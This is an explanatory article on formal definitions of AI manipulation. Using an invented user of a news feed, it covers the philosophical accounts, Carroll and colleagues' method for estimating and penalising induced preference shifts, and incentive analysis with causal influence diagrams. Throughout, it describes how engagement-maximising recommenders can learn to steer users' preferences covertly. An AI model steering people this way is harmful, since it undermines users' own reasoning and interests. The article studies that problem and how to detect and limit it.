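# Formal definitions of AI manipulation: natural preference shifts, causal influence and intent

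## What are formal definitions of AI manipulation trying to capture?

Formal definitions of AI manipulation are attempts to state mathematically when a computer system influences a person wrongfully. Machine-learning researchers have written most of them since about 2020, so that engineers can measure manipulation in a system and train the system to avoid it. Both tasks need a definition that a computer can evaluate, and the everyday meaning of "manipulation" is too loose for that. People apply the word to con men, sulking relatives, advertisers and election campaigns, and philosophers still disagree about what these have in common.

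A definition of AI manipulation has to settle whether cases like the following invented one count. A company runs a news feed and trains its software to get as many clicks as possible. One user, Ines, starts the year reading about football, recipes, local news and some politics. In January, about 10 per cent of the stories she opens are about immigration. By June the figure is 50 per cent, and she has strong views on the subject. Nobody at the company planned this. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) surveys existing definitions with this sort of case in mind, where a system may come to manipulate people without its designers intending it.

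The facts so far don't settle whether the feed manipulated Ines. Perhaps an election in May had the whole country reading about immigration. Perhaps the software only followed her clicks, or perhaps it pushed the topic because people who become absorbed in it click more. She may or may not understand how the feed works, and she may be better informed than she was in January or only angrier. A formal definition has to specify which of these facts determine whether she was manipulated.

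### Influence and its kinds

Influence is the neutral term for any difference that a system makes to a person's beliefs, preferences or behaviour. Measuring it requires a baseline, which is a course of events to compare against, such as what Ines would have read if the feed had never existed. In *Online Manipulation*, a law-review article on digital platforms, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) start by describing manipulation as an attempt to change how a person would behave without the manipulator's intervention, and that behaviour is the baseline. They also warn that a person free of all influence is a fiction. Whoever picks the baseline for Ines must therefore choose which influences to leave in.

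Persuasion, in the narrow sense that Susser and colleagues use, means giving someone reasons that she can examine. The feed persuades Ines if it shows her an article arguing that new visa rules will leave her local hospital short of nurses and she finds the argument good. Coercion means taking away every acceptable alternative. The company coerces Ines if it locks her account until she has read ten immigration stories. She can still use her judgment to see that she has to comply, and she knows what is happening to her.

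Deception gives a person false beliefs, as when the feed carries an invented crime report. Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, because true statements can manipulate too. In their example, someone tries to keep another person off a plane by talking about real recent crashes. For Ines, the equivalent would be accurate stories that arrive on the evenings when she is most anxious. Usage varies. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" for any influence aimed at belief or behaviour, so manipulation is a harmful subset of persuasion. It distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion in much the same way.

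### What philosophers think is wrong with it

If manipulation is wrongful influence, a definition still has to say what makes it wrongful. The philosopher Allen Wood argues that moral argument goes better when a word like "manipulation" picks out objective facts that give a reason for condemnation, and most philosophers agree with him. A formal definition also has to pick out such facts, because a computer can't evaluate "wrongful".

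*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018; revised by Robert Noggle, March 2026) sorts most accounts of manipulation into three families. In one, manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. A strict reading of this view excludes guilt trips and nagging, which hardly stop anyone from deliberating, while a looser reading that counts any non-rational influence includes dressing up for a job interview and graphic warnings about smoking.

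On a second view, manipulation is trickery. The manipulator gets the target to adopt a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or too much attention to something that matters little. Iago does this to Othello. This view seems to fit Ines best, since her attention has moved a long way. But applying it requires a judgment about how much attention immigration deserves from her, which click logs don't contain. The view also doesn't easily explain why peer pressure and nagging would be manipulative, since they involve no trick.

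Those tactics are the best cases for the third view, that manipulation is pressure short of coercion. For example, a patient might take a drug because his doctor will clearly be annoyed if he refuses. Most writers who discuss pressure claim only that some manipulation works this way.

Susser and colleagues defend the narrower idea that manipulation is hidden influence, using two stories. In the first, you love martinis but shouldn't drink, and your friends put the finest ones in front of you. You give in, but on this account they haven't manipulated you, because you saw what they were doing. In the second, you have agreed that you shouldn't drink that evening, and different friends quietly post articles about alcohol and weight gain where they know you will see them. You stay sober, which is what you think best, but on this account your friends have still manipulated you, so manipulation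 need not be harmful. The verdict on the first story is harder to accept, because by the same reasoning an open guilt trip isn't manipulation, and many people would say that it is.

A definition must also specify what has to stay hidden. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked whether a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues answer that people can manage with reliable assumptions, and that an influence is hidden when it makes those assumptions wrong. Smokers can guess why the pictures are there, but their guess would be wrong if the alcohol lobby had paid for the pictures to move people from smoking to drinking. By this test, the feed's influence on Ines is hidden if she thinks the feed follows her tastes when in fact it shapes them.

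But Susser and colleagues require the hiding to be intentional, and nobody at the company intended anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out content and notifications and keeps whatever raises engagement. The algorithm might end up using influences that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One could drop the requirement of intent, keep it and deny that algorithms manipulate, or allow that they manipulate in a looser sense. Another option is Michael Klenk's "indifference criterion", which *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) extends to automated systems. Under this criterion, an influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and is not explained by the aim of revealing reasons to the person. Ines's feed qualifies because the quality of her reasons plays no part in what it selects. A click-driven feed that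 had turned her toward gardening would also qualify, which suggests that the criterion is broad.

### Four features that come apart

Carroll and colleagues find four features in earlier definitions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. None of them lines up neatly with manipulation.

A system has an incentive to change someone if doing so raises the score it receives in training. Software that picks the order of maths exercises has an incentive to change what its students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive. An untrained system that acts at random has no such incentive, but it could, by extraordinary luck, do everything a skilled manipulator does.

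Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. They make no claim about consciousness, and people can apparently manipulate without conscious intent. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who, without consciously meaning to, makes neglectful relatives feel guilty by showering them with extravagant gifts. But Carroll and colleagues think a definition that ignores intent would be too lax, because it would count some accidents as manipulation. For example, a system trying out random actions may once do something covert and harmful that would also have raised its score.

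Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. A teenager nagging for a phone is not covert. Almost all software is covert to some degree, because so few users know how it works, but it need not be manipulative; a feed can rank recipes by a secret formula without manipulating anyone. Carroll and colleagues still lean toward making covertness a requirement for manipulation. They admit that it is awkward to measure, since asking a user whether a feed changed her may itself prompt her to say yes.

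The second martini story involves no harm, and arguably neither do organ-donor forms that register people unless they opt out, which greatly raise registrations by relying on inertia. Akbulut and colleagues handle such cases by distinguishing two kinds of harm. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to reason her way to a decision, and on their definition manipulation always involves it. Outcome harm is a change that goes against her interests, which may or may not follow. The distinction matters for measurement because researchers can look for process harm in what a system does, but they need evidence about what happened to the person to identify outcome harm.

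Some recent work doesn't require a fixed set of features. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as "often" covert. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) offers a taxonomy of features, including hidden intent, exploited vulnerabilities and personal targeting, and a case need not show all of them. This approach suits a person checking transcripts against a list, but it is less useful for training, where someone has to decide how much weight to give each feature before a computer can calculate a score.

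### The machinery

Ines's feed is a recommender system, software that chooses which items to show a user. Its reward is the number it is trained to increase, here one point per click. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, for example "if she opened the last immigration story, show another".

Researchers usually describe such a problem as a Markov decision process. This has four parts: the possible states of the world, the actions available, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and the reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that still matters. Training looks for a policy that makes the expected total reward

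$$E\left[r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_H\right]$$

as large as possible, where $H$ is the planning horizon, the number of steps ahead that count.

The choice of horizon can determine whether the best policy changes the user's preferences. Say the feed shows Ines one story a day. She clicks a story on some varied topic with probability 0.5 and an immigration story with probability 0.4. After seeing five immigration stories, she becomes more interested in the subject and clicks immigration stories with probability 0.8. The state is the number of immigration stories she has seen, up to five. With a horizon of one day, the best policy shows varied stories, because 0.5 beats 0.4. Over thirty days, varied stories bring 15 expected clicks, while immigration stories every day bring $5 \times 0.4 + 25 \times 0.8 = 22$. Immigration stories become the better choice at seven days, with 3.6 expected clicks against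 3.5. Nobody told the software to change Ines's interests, but doing so maximizes expected clicks when the horizon is long enough.

Short horizons are not a complete safeguard. Carroll and colleagues point out that a company may still select for long-term effects if it keeps retraining and adjusting a short-horizon system and keeps the versions that earn most. They also note the irony that platforms became interested in long-term objectives partly to reduce clickbait.

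The remaining tools concern cause and effect. A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, giving its value in terms of its direct causes and some background factors. A crude one for Ines might be

$$I_{\text{June}} = I_{\text{January}} + 0.5\,S + U,$$

where $I$ is the percentage of her reading that concerns immigration, $S$ is the percentage of immigration stories in her feed, and $U$ stands for everything else, such as the election. An intervention sets one variable by hand and leaves the other equations alone. The company could, for instance, fix $S$ at 20 whatever Ines clicks.

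A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened to a particular person had something been different. If Ines went from 10 to 50 while $S$ was 60, then $U$ must have been 10 for her. With the same $U$ but $S$ set to 20, her June figure would be 30, so the feed accounts for 20 points of the 40-point rise. With $S$ set to zero, her figure would be 20, so the feed accounts for 30 points. Both answers are correct, but they use different baselines. In practice nobody knows the 0.5 either, so researchers have to estimate or assume it.

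A causal influence diagram shows such a model from the system's side. Decision nodes mark what the system chooses, utility nodes mark what training makes it maximise, and structure nodes mark the rest of the world. In Ines's diagram, one arrow runs from today's story to today's click and another to tomorrow's interest, which affects tomorrow's click. The right diagram can be hard to draw. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person's beliefs and preferences always separate cleanly into different nodes, and a trained system may represent that person quite differently.

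### Three questions about Ines

Researchers who study natural preference shifts ask how far Ines's interests have moved from where they would have gone without the feed's steering. The original work approximates that natural course with a recommender that picks at random. Researchers who study incentives use the arrows in the diagram to determine whether the feed could gain clicks by changing her. Those who study intent ask whether the change in Ines was part of the reason the feed's policy was chosen over an alternative.

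The answers can differ for the same feed. Suppose Ines clicks early immigration stories with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4, and the horizon is a single day. The feed now shows her immigration every day because it earns the most clicks that day. Her interest climbs well past where a random mix of stories would have left it, so the feed fails the first test. It passes the other two because tomorrow's clicks don't count toward the reward, so the change in her doesn't increase the reward and isn't part of the reason for the policy.

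## How is a natural preference shift estimated and penalised?

Measuring how far Ines's interests have moved from their natural course requires one number for her interests in June and another for what they would have been in June without the feed's steering. Click logs contain neither number, but *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate both and to train a recommender that keeps them close together. Carroll and colleagues want companies to run this check before releasing a new recommender, so the method has to predict the recommender's effects before anyone has used it.

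### Preferences as vectors

The method describes each item of content by a list of numbers, $x$, and a user's preferences at time $t$ by another list of the same length, $u_t$. An item's value to the user is

$$\hat r_t(u_t) = u_t^\top x_t,$$

which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Suppose there are only two numbers, one for football and one for immigration. A football story is $(1,0)$ and an immigration story is $(0,1)$. If Ines's preferences in January are $(0.8, 0.6)$, a football story is worth 0.8 to her and an immigration story 0.6. Carroll and colleagues call this quantity engagement, and they don't claim that it measures what is good for her. A recommender could overwrite a user's preferences completely and still score well on it, provided that she liked the content afterwards.

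At each step the recommender shows a slate, which is a list of items, and the user picks one. The logs record slates and picks but not preferences, so the method needs an assumption about how preferences produce picks. Carroll and colleagues use the conditional logit model, a standard tool in economics:

$$P(x_t = x \mid s_t, u_t) \propto P(s_t = x)\, e^{\beta x^\top u_t}.$$

The first factor is the share of the slate $s_t$ that consists of items like $x$. $\beta$ sets how consistently the user picks what she prefers. If half the slate is football and half is immigration, Ines, with her January preferences, picks football 60 per cent of the time when $\beta$ is 2 and 69 per cent when it is 4. When $\beta$ is zero, her preferences make no difference.

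The estimate depends heavily on this assumption. In the formula, $\beta$ and $u_t$ appear only multiplied together, so clicks alone don't show whether a user has strong tastes or picks consistently. The experiments remove this ambiguity by stipulating that every preference vector has length 1. Carroll and colleagues argue that some assumption of this kind is almost unavoidable. Baum-Welch, the classic algorithm for learning a hidden process and its link to the observations together, requires the hidden process to be linear and its number of dimensions to be known, and they expect neither to hold for people. They also point out that the earlier studies of preference shifts they knew of assumed the whole process by which preferences change, which is a much bigger assumption.

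That defence is reasonable, but the choice model may still be wrong. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera, in *From Monolith to Mosaic*, criticise the common practice of giving all simulated users the same choice model, because people differ in how they decide. If Ines clicks on impulse while her neighbour reads the whole slate first, using a single $\beta$ for both will make a difference in habits look like a difference in preferences.

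### Predicting the effect of an untried feed

The remaining unknown is how preferences change. Ines's next preferences depend on her internal state, which includes her present preferences and anything else that affects how they change, such as what she expects the feed to show her. Carroll and colleagues learn the rules of change from data, whereas researchers have often taken them from existing theories. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) contrasts the two approaches and gives biased assimilation, in which people update toward whatever agrees with what they already believe, as an example of a theory-based model.

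They train a neural network on past slates and clicks. Its input is everything a user has seen and picked so far, and its output is a probability distribution over her preferences at the next step. The choice model then converts this distribution and the next slate into a prediction of her next click:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid s_{0:t+1}, x_{0:t}) = \sum_{u} P(x_{t+1} \mid u, s_{t+1})\, P(u \mid s_{0:t}, x_{0:t}).$$

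Training adjusts the network until the predicted clicks match the real ones. The training data don't include preferences. But if the network estimates Ines's preferences wrongly, it will usually predict the wrong clicks, and training will correct the estimate.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that two different distributions over preferences can predict exactly the same clicks, in which case more data of the same kind can't show which is right. In their experiments, restricting the shape of the distribution was enough for the network to recover good estimates, but they could confirm that only because they had simulated the users and knew their true preferences.

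The trained network can simulate how Ines's preferences would change under a new policy, $\pi'$. It estimates tomorrow's preferences from her history up to today. The new policy produces a slate, the choice model gives the probability of each click, and the program draws one click using those probabilities. The program adds the slate and click to her history as if they had happened, and repeats the process up to the chosen horizon. Averaging many runs gives a forecast of her preferences under a feed she has never used.

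If the forecast starts in June, everything the old feed did to Ines before then becomes part of her natural starting point. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a second procedure. One network uses later clicks to estimate a user's preferences before she used the system, and another predicts how those preferences would have developed under a different policy. The first network recovers only her initial preferences, not the rest of her internal state, so some information is lost. In tests, this procedure was somewhat less accurate than the plain forecast.

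Both procedures extrapolate, so they are reliable only if the logs contain slates reasonably like those the new policy would show. Richer logs would help. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes recording, next to each item a user saw, another item the system could have shown instead and the relative probability of the two. These records let analysts estimate some causal effects of recommendations even when hidden factors influence both the user's preferences and the set of candidate items. Analysts would still need something like the choice model to infer preferences from clicks.

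### Shifts that count as safe

Suppose the network forecasts that a new feed will take Ines from $(0.8, 0.6)$ to $(0.6, 0.8)$. The company still has to decide whether that shift is a problem. Carroll and colleagues choose some courses of change that they somewhat trust, call them "safe shifts", and flag any policy whose effects depart far from them. This avoids having to define a bad shift. A flagged policy should be investigated, but it isn't necessarily manipulative. Since nobody can list every harmless way for a person to change, the method will also flag some harmless policies, which Carroll and colleagues accept.

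Their simplest safe shift keeps the user's preferences at their initial value, $u_0$. Any departure from Ines's tastes in January then looks suspicious, including a new interest in gardening. They call this proposal very crude and say nobody should want a system that works to keep people as they are.

The other safe shift allows for people's preferences changing anyway. It is based on an ideal, "omniscient" user who has direct access to all content, can take it all in, and fully controls how her own preferences develop. No such user exists, so Carroll and colleagues approximate her with an ordinary user of a random recommender, whose slates have the same mix of content as the whole catalogue. They call the resulting changes natural preference shifts.

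The random recommender can't steer anyone, but it also doesn't give Ines time to read everything. Carroll and colleagues also describe it as an approximation to having no recommender, which is a different ideal, since without the feed Ines might read one newspaper. Random slates reflect the mix of stories in the catalogue, so her "natural" exposure to immigration stories would rise if the company bought more of them. Improving the estimator would not settle whether such a standard deserves the name "natural", because that is a question about values.

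### The measure of distance

To compare the shift that a policy $\pi$ induces with a safe one, Carroll and colleagues take the items that the user picked under $\pi$ and value them twice, once by the preferences she developed under $\pi$ and once by the preferences she would have had under the safe shift. The measure is the difference, summed over time:

$$D(u^{\pi}_{0:T}, u^{\text{safe}}_{0:T}) = \sum_t E\left[(x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\pi} - (x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right].$$

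Suppose the feed has brought Ines to $(0.6, 0.8)$, while a random recommender would have left her at $(0.8, 0.6)$. If she picks an immigration story on each of ten days, each story is worth 0.8 to her now and would have been worth 0.6 under the random recommender, so $D$ is 2. This is a sensible measure because the company can use it to check whether Ines would also have valued what she now reads if she had never used its feed.

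But suppose she picks a football story on each of the ten days instead. Her two sets of preferences are the same as before, but $D$ is now $-2$, and a true distance is never negative. A true distance is also zero only between identical things, whereas $D$ can be zero when the two sets of preferences differ. For example, take the football story $(1,0)$, induced preferences of $(0.6, 0.8)$ and safe preferences of $(0.6, -0.8)$. The story is worth 0.6 under both, so $D$ is zero, although Ines likes immigration stories under the induced preferences and strongly dislikes them under the safe ones.

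This is because $D$ depends only on how much she values the items she picks. If a feed changed Ines's attitude to immigration through its sports coverage, and she kept picking sports stories that she would have valued equally without that change, $D$ would be unaffected. Carroll and colleagues say that other measures could easily replace $D$.

The training objective is engagement minus a weighted penalty for each of the two safe shifts:

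$$\sum_t E\left[\hat r_t(u_t^{\pi})\right] - \nu_1 D(u^{\pi}_{0:T}, u_0) - \nu_2 D(u^{\pi}_{0:T}, u^{\text{rnd}}_{0:T}).$$

Here $u^{\text{rnd}}$ stands for preferences under the random recommender, and $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are the weights. Each $D$ contains the engagement term, so the terms combine. Writing $V_t(u)$ for the value, by the lights of preferences $u$, of the item that the user picks at step $t$ under $\pi$, the objective becomes

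$$\sum_t E\left[\nu_1 V_t(u_0) + \nu_2 V_t(u^{\text{rnd}}_t) + (1-\nu_1-\nu_2)\,V_t(u^{\pi}_t)\right].$$

(The pseudocode in the paper's appendix prints a plus sign before $D$, but the derivation subtracts it, and anyone reimplementing the method should do the same.)

In practice, the penalty for changing the user therefore works as a reward for showing her things that other versions of her would also have liked. In the experiments, the three terms have equal weight, so $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are each one third. If $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ added up to 1, the user's actual preferences would affect the objective only through what she picks.

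### The simulated experiment

Nobody can look up a real person's true preferences to check an estimate of them, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. They represented each preference and each item as an angle on a circle. An item's value to a user was the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at 90 degrees and $-1$ on the opposite side. The available content was spread evenly around the circle. Users' initial preferences were centred near 130 degrees, with a standard deviation of 20 degrees.

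The simulated users' preferences followed a rule adapted from work by the economist B. Douglas Bernheim and colleagues, in which people drift toward preferences that are convenient to have. The users moved toward tastes they expected the feed to satisfy, and they expected future slates to resemble the most common items in the current one.

The experimenters also built in two attractor points by making $\beta$ vary around the circle, with a local peak of 1 at 80 degrees and a higher peak of 4 at 270. Users near 270 degrees therefore pick what they like much more reliably. Under the logit formula, a user at 270 degrees who sees an even mix of everything gets an average engagement of about 0.86 per pick, against about 0.45 for a user at 80 degrees. A recommender with a long horizon can gain a lot by shifting users' preferences from 130 degrees to 270. Carroll and colleagues say they chose the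 setting so that a system would act on this incentive. The experiment is therefore a fair test of whether the method can detect such steering, but it doesn't measure how often real recommenders steer.

The data consisted of 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each, 7,500 for training and 2,500 for validation. In half of them, the logged recommender showed an even mix of content 80 per cent of the time, as the random recommender always does. The network therefore had plenty of evidence about behaviour close to the natural course, more than it would get from a commercial feed that rarely shows random slates.

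The network predicted users' next preferences about as well as exact statistical inference that had access to the true rules for how preferences change. It also reproduced the preference drift of 1,000 users under the random recommender, which had not generated the training data. Its preference predictions were still about as good with a moderately wrong choice model, but larger errors in that model made them worse. Larger errors also made the network worse at predicting clicks, which an engineer could observe on a real platform.

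Carroll and colleagues then trained four recommenders. Two were myopic, maximising only the current step's reward, and two used reinforcement learning (RL) to maximise long-run reward. One of each kind had the penalty. To keep errors in the learned network out of the results, they first trained and scored all four with full access to the simulated users and the true rules by which those users change. The table shows the average totals over 1,000 trajectories. The last two rows are differences calculated from the rows above.

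| | Myopic | RL | Myopic, penalised | RL, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of picked items by current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Value by initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Value by preferences under the random recommender | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |
| $D$ from initial preferences | 3.72 | 7.57 | 2.59 | −0.93 |
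| $D$ from natural shifts | 3.70 | 8.58 | 3.10 | 0.71 |

The unpenalised RL recommender got the most engagement. But the items users picked had zero net value by their initial preferences, and negative value by the preferences they would have had under the random recommender. The paper's plots show that RL gathered users tightly in one region of the circle, while under the random recommender they drifted toward the other attractor. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction as RL, but less strongly, even though their later preferences did not affect its objective.

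The penalty cut the RL system's engagement by 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28, which left it below the plain myopic recommender. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, which seems to understate it. A company might prefer the penalised myopic system, which beat its unpenalised version on engagement and on both safe-shift measures. That result is hard to interpret, because a myopic system pursues the penalised objective one step at a time, and Carroll and colleagues describe its behaviour as somewhat arbitrary.

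The $-0.93$ for penalised RL shows that the negative distance in the Ines example also occurs in real output. On average, the items users picked suited their initial preferences better than their preferences at the time. Because the objective subtracts $D$, this gave the system a small bonus.

The paper's introduction reports that RL scores 35 per cent worse on the metric than the myopic policy, which scores 40 per cent worse than the penalised one. These percentages come from the sums in the table, and with equal weights the sum is the quantity that the penalised systems were trained to increase. The rise from 6.33 to 16.05 therefore shows that RL can optimise the penalised objective, but not that users are better off. A badly chosen penalty could have produced a rise just as large.

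Carroll and colleagues also plotted users' preferences, which were closer to the initial and natural ones under penalised RL than under unpenalised RL. This provides some evidence beyond the score, because the objective rewards the choice of items rather than closeness itself, so the result was not guaranteed. However, they judged the plots by eye, and they had placed the suspicious attractor in the simulated world themselves.

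### Results with a learned model of users

A real company would not know the true rules for how its users change, so it would have to use the learned network to simulate users during training and then to compute the score.

The network worked well as a stand-in for the true users. Carroll and colleagues trained a penalised RL system entirely on clicks simulated by the network, then scored it on the true users. Its sum was 15.52, close to the 16.05 of the system trained directly on the true users.

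The network was less reliable for measurement. It estimated the value of the items picked under unpenalised RL, judged by the users' natural preferences, at 2.05, when the correct figure was $-1.09$. Its estimate of $D$ from natural shifts was therefore 3.53, when the true value was 8.58. Carroll and colleagues stress that the estimates still put the penalised system ahead of the unpenalised one, by 14.87 to 8.91. A company could therefore have chosen correctly between the two, but if it blocked only recommenders with an estimated $D$ above 5, it would have released the unpenalised one. The estimates also ranked the two penalised systems in the wrong order, though by a small margin.

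The method has further limits when applied to real people. The simulated users had expectations only about the feed's content, whereas Ines's interest in immigration also depends on her beliefs about the world. Learning how such beliefs change would probably take more data, and more varied data. Simulated users also had to pick something at every step and couldn't close the app, so a dull feed never lost any users. Finally, the method defines "preferences" as whatever explains a person's choices at that moment. If Ines reads angry stories at midnight and wishes the next morning that she hadn't, the method records a preference for angry stories but cannot represent her wish.

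### Evidence from real users

There appears to be no published test of this estimator on real users. Later studies have measured some of what it would need, and they show why measuring all of it is difficult.

Ordinary logs show a lot of change but not its cause. *MEMOIR* (2026) compares the categories of products that people reviewed on Amazon in successive periods and finds a mean Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.795, on a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. That is very high, but someone who buys a laptop one year and boots the next may have the same tastes throughout. *MEMOIR* uses the figure to argue that recommenders should follow changing preferences. *PEARL* (2026) similarly treats "natural drift" as a gradual change to which a recommender should adapt. Neither paper separates the changes that a recommender causes from other changes.

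*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) addressed manipulation more directly, using data on Amazon's book recommendations. It did not need a natural course because it used a different measure, Barrier-to-Exit, which is meant to measure how hard a recommender makes it for people to change their preferences. The barrier grew over time, but the study did not claim to have found conclusive evidence of manipulation. It had only a biased fraction of the data Amazon's system uses.

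Experiments can identify causes, but the large ones mostly measure choices rather than preferences. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a test at Netflix with eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, each group saw more recommendations from one category, such as films or series, in place of a random selection of others. The test gives good evidence about what people watch when a title is more prominent, but it doesn't show whether they came to like that category more, since they may simply have picked what was in front of them.

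*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) used automated accounts trained on the viewing histories of real people, drawn from a panel of 87,988. Some accounts then followed fixed rules for what to watch, while others continued the real user's behaviour. Comparing the two groups separated the recommender's contribution to partisan viewing from the user's own. This is the kind of counterfactual Carroll and colleagues want, obtained on a live platform. But bots have no preferences to shift, so the method can measure what the recommender offers but not how it changes people's preferences.

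*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) tracked the preferences of real people over 20 daily sessions with AI systems. The experimenters adjusted the systems to seek or avoid a relationship with the user, at various strengths, and randomly assigned people to them. Random assignment replaces the learned simulator, but it loses the advantage Carroll and colleagues wanted, because people have to use the questionable system before anyone can measure its effect.

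Even a good forecast of a policy's effects may not hold if the policy changes. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that showed users "sleep reminders" to reduce late-night viewing. Late-night engagement rose by 14.75 per cent and overall use by 2.18 per cent, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment. They attribute this to the popularity of the reminder content, which led the recommender to learn from the new clicks and change what it showed. A forecast that held the recommender's policy constant would have missed this.

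Simulated people based on language models might eventually forecast better. *SimUSER* (2025) had 50 such agents browse a catalogue of only action and horror films, and asked them to rate 500 random films. The agents tended to rate the over-represented genres higher, especially after 20 pages of browsing, which matches the known effect of repeated exposure on people. The paper calls for validation on other datasets. Reproducing one known effect also falls far short of predicting how a particular person will change.

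### Other ways to limit a shift

The closest recent relative of the penalty is a constraint. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, would let a system pursue a user's estimated well-being only within a budget for how much it changes her. They compare her expected preferences $\theta_t$ under the system's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) = d\left(E_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, E_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right).$$

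The sum of these differences over time must stay below a budget $B$, and no single difference may exceed a limit $\delta_{\max}$, set to prevent rapid shifts. They suggest using ordinary distances between vectors, or divergences between probability distributions, for $d$. These measures avoid the main defect of $D$. In the example with preferences of $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$, the straight-line distance is 1.6, whatever the user is reading.

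The formula has a weakness because it compares only expected preferences. A policy that is equally likely to push Ines to either of two opposite extremes has the same expectation as one that leaves her in the middle, so the straight-line distance between the two policies is zero. Comparing the full distributions would fix this. Kanwal and Tran sketch the scheme without experiments and leave the budget, the speed limit and the baseline open. They suggest that a human tutor might be the right baseline for an educational system.

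*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) uses a model of preference change for a different purpose, to find recommendations that lead users to choose harmful content less often. Its recommender never shows harmful content, but users can find some elsewhere. The best recommendations differ drastically depending on whether the model lets preferences change. Such a recommender may do good by shifting users' preferences away from their natural course, but a penalty on departures from that course would penalise the recommender for doing so.

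Users can also limit the shift themselves. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models someone whose opinion moves as she clicks on recommendations. If she gradually stops clicking, her opinion returns to her "innate" one, but in the long run she gets no benefit from the system. With an adaptive rule, she instead chooses how much drift she will tolerate and reduces her clicking as needed to stay within it, so she can keep using the feed at a moderate rate. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) extends the analysis to a social network and finds that, when everyone else is passive, the adaptive rule limits one user's expected drift better than a fixed rate of clicking does. Both models take the innate opinion as given, so Ines could follow the rule only if she knew what she would think about immigration had the feed never influenced her.

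## When does an AI system gain from changing its user?

An engineer can look at how the feed earns its reward and work out whether changing Ines would increase it, even if nobody knows what she would think about immigration without the feed. *Agent Incentives* (2021), by Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and colleagues, defines this kind of gain and gives a test for it that needs only a causal influence diagram.

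### The definition and the path test

The definition covers a single decision, so treat the feed's schedule for a whole month as one choice, $D$. Let $X$ be Ines's interest in immigration and $U$ the total number of clicks. The feed has an instrumental control incentive over $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is some alternative decision $d$ such that

$$E_{\pi^*}\left[U_{X_d} \mid pa_D\right] \neq E_{\pi^*}\left[U \mid pa_D\right].$$

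Here $pa_D$ is the information available when the system decides. $U_{X_d}$ is the reward the system would get if it kept its actual decision but $X$ took the value it would have had under decision $d$.

In the earlier example, a month of immigration stories earns 22 clicks and a month of varied stories earns 15, so immigration is optimal. If Ines saw the immigration stories but had the level of interest she would have had after a month of varied ones, she would click with probability 0.4 throughout, making 12 clicks. Because 12 differs from 22, the feed has an instrumental control incentive over her interest. The immigration stories are optimal only because they change her interest, since without that change they would earn fewer clicks than varied stories.

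A company rarely has these numbers, but it may know which things affect which. *Agent Incentives* proves that a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive over $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to a utility node through $X$:

$$D \to \dots \to X \to \dots \to U.$$

"Admits" means some set of numbers consistent with the arrows would produce the incentive. Without such a path, no numbers can produce it.

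*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) defined an earlier, broader concept, "intervention incentives", which covers anything the system would benefit from controlling. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) objected in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* that this includes events the system cannot bring about. Ines's feed might earn more clicks if the government called an election, but it can't make the government do so. The newer concept covers only what an agent is "both able and willing to control", as *Incentives from a causal perspective* puts it.

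### Two rewards for the same feed

If the company rewards the feed for all of Ines's future clicks, the diagram has a path from today's story to her interest and on to later clicks, so it admits the incentive. *Agent Incentives* uses a similar news feed as an example, then changes the reward so that the feed is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences.

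Suppose the company fits such a model to Ines in January and freezes it. The model predicts that she will click varied stories with probability 0.5 and immigration stories with probability 0.4, however many she has seen. A month of immigration stories now earns 12 points and a month of varied stories earns 15. The feed can still change her interest, but no arrow leads from her interest to the reward, so the incentive to change it is gone. Later work builds a training method on this idea.

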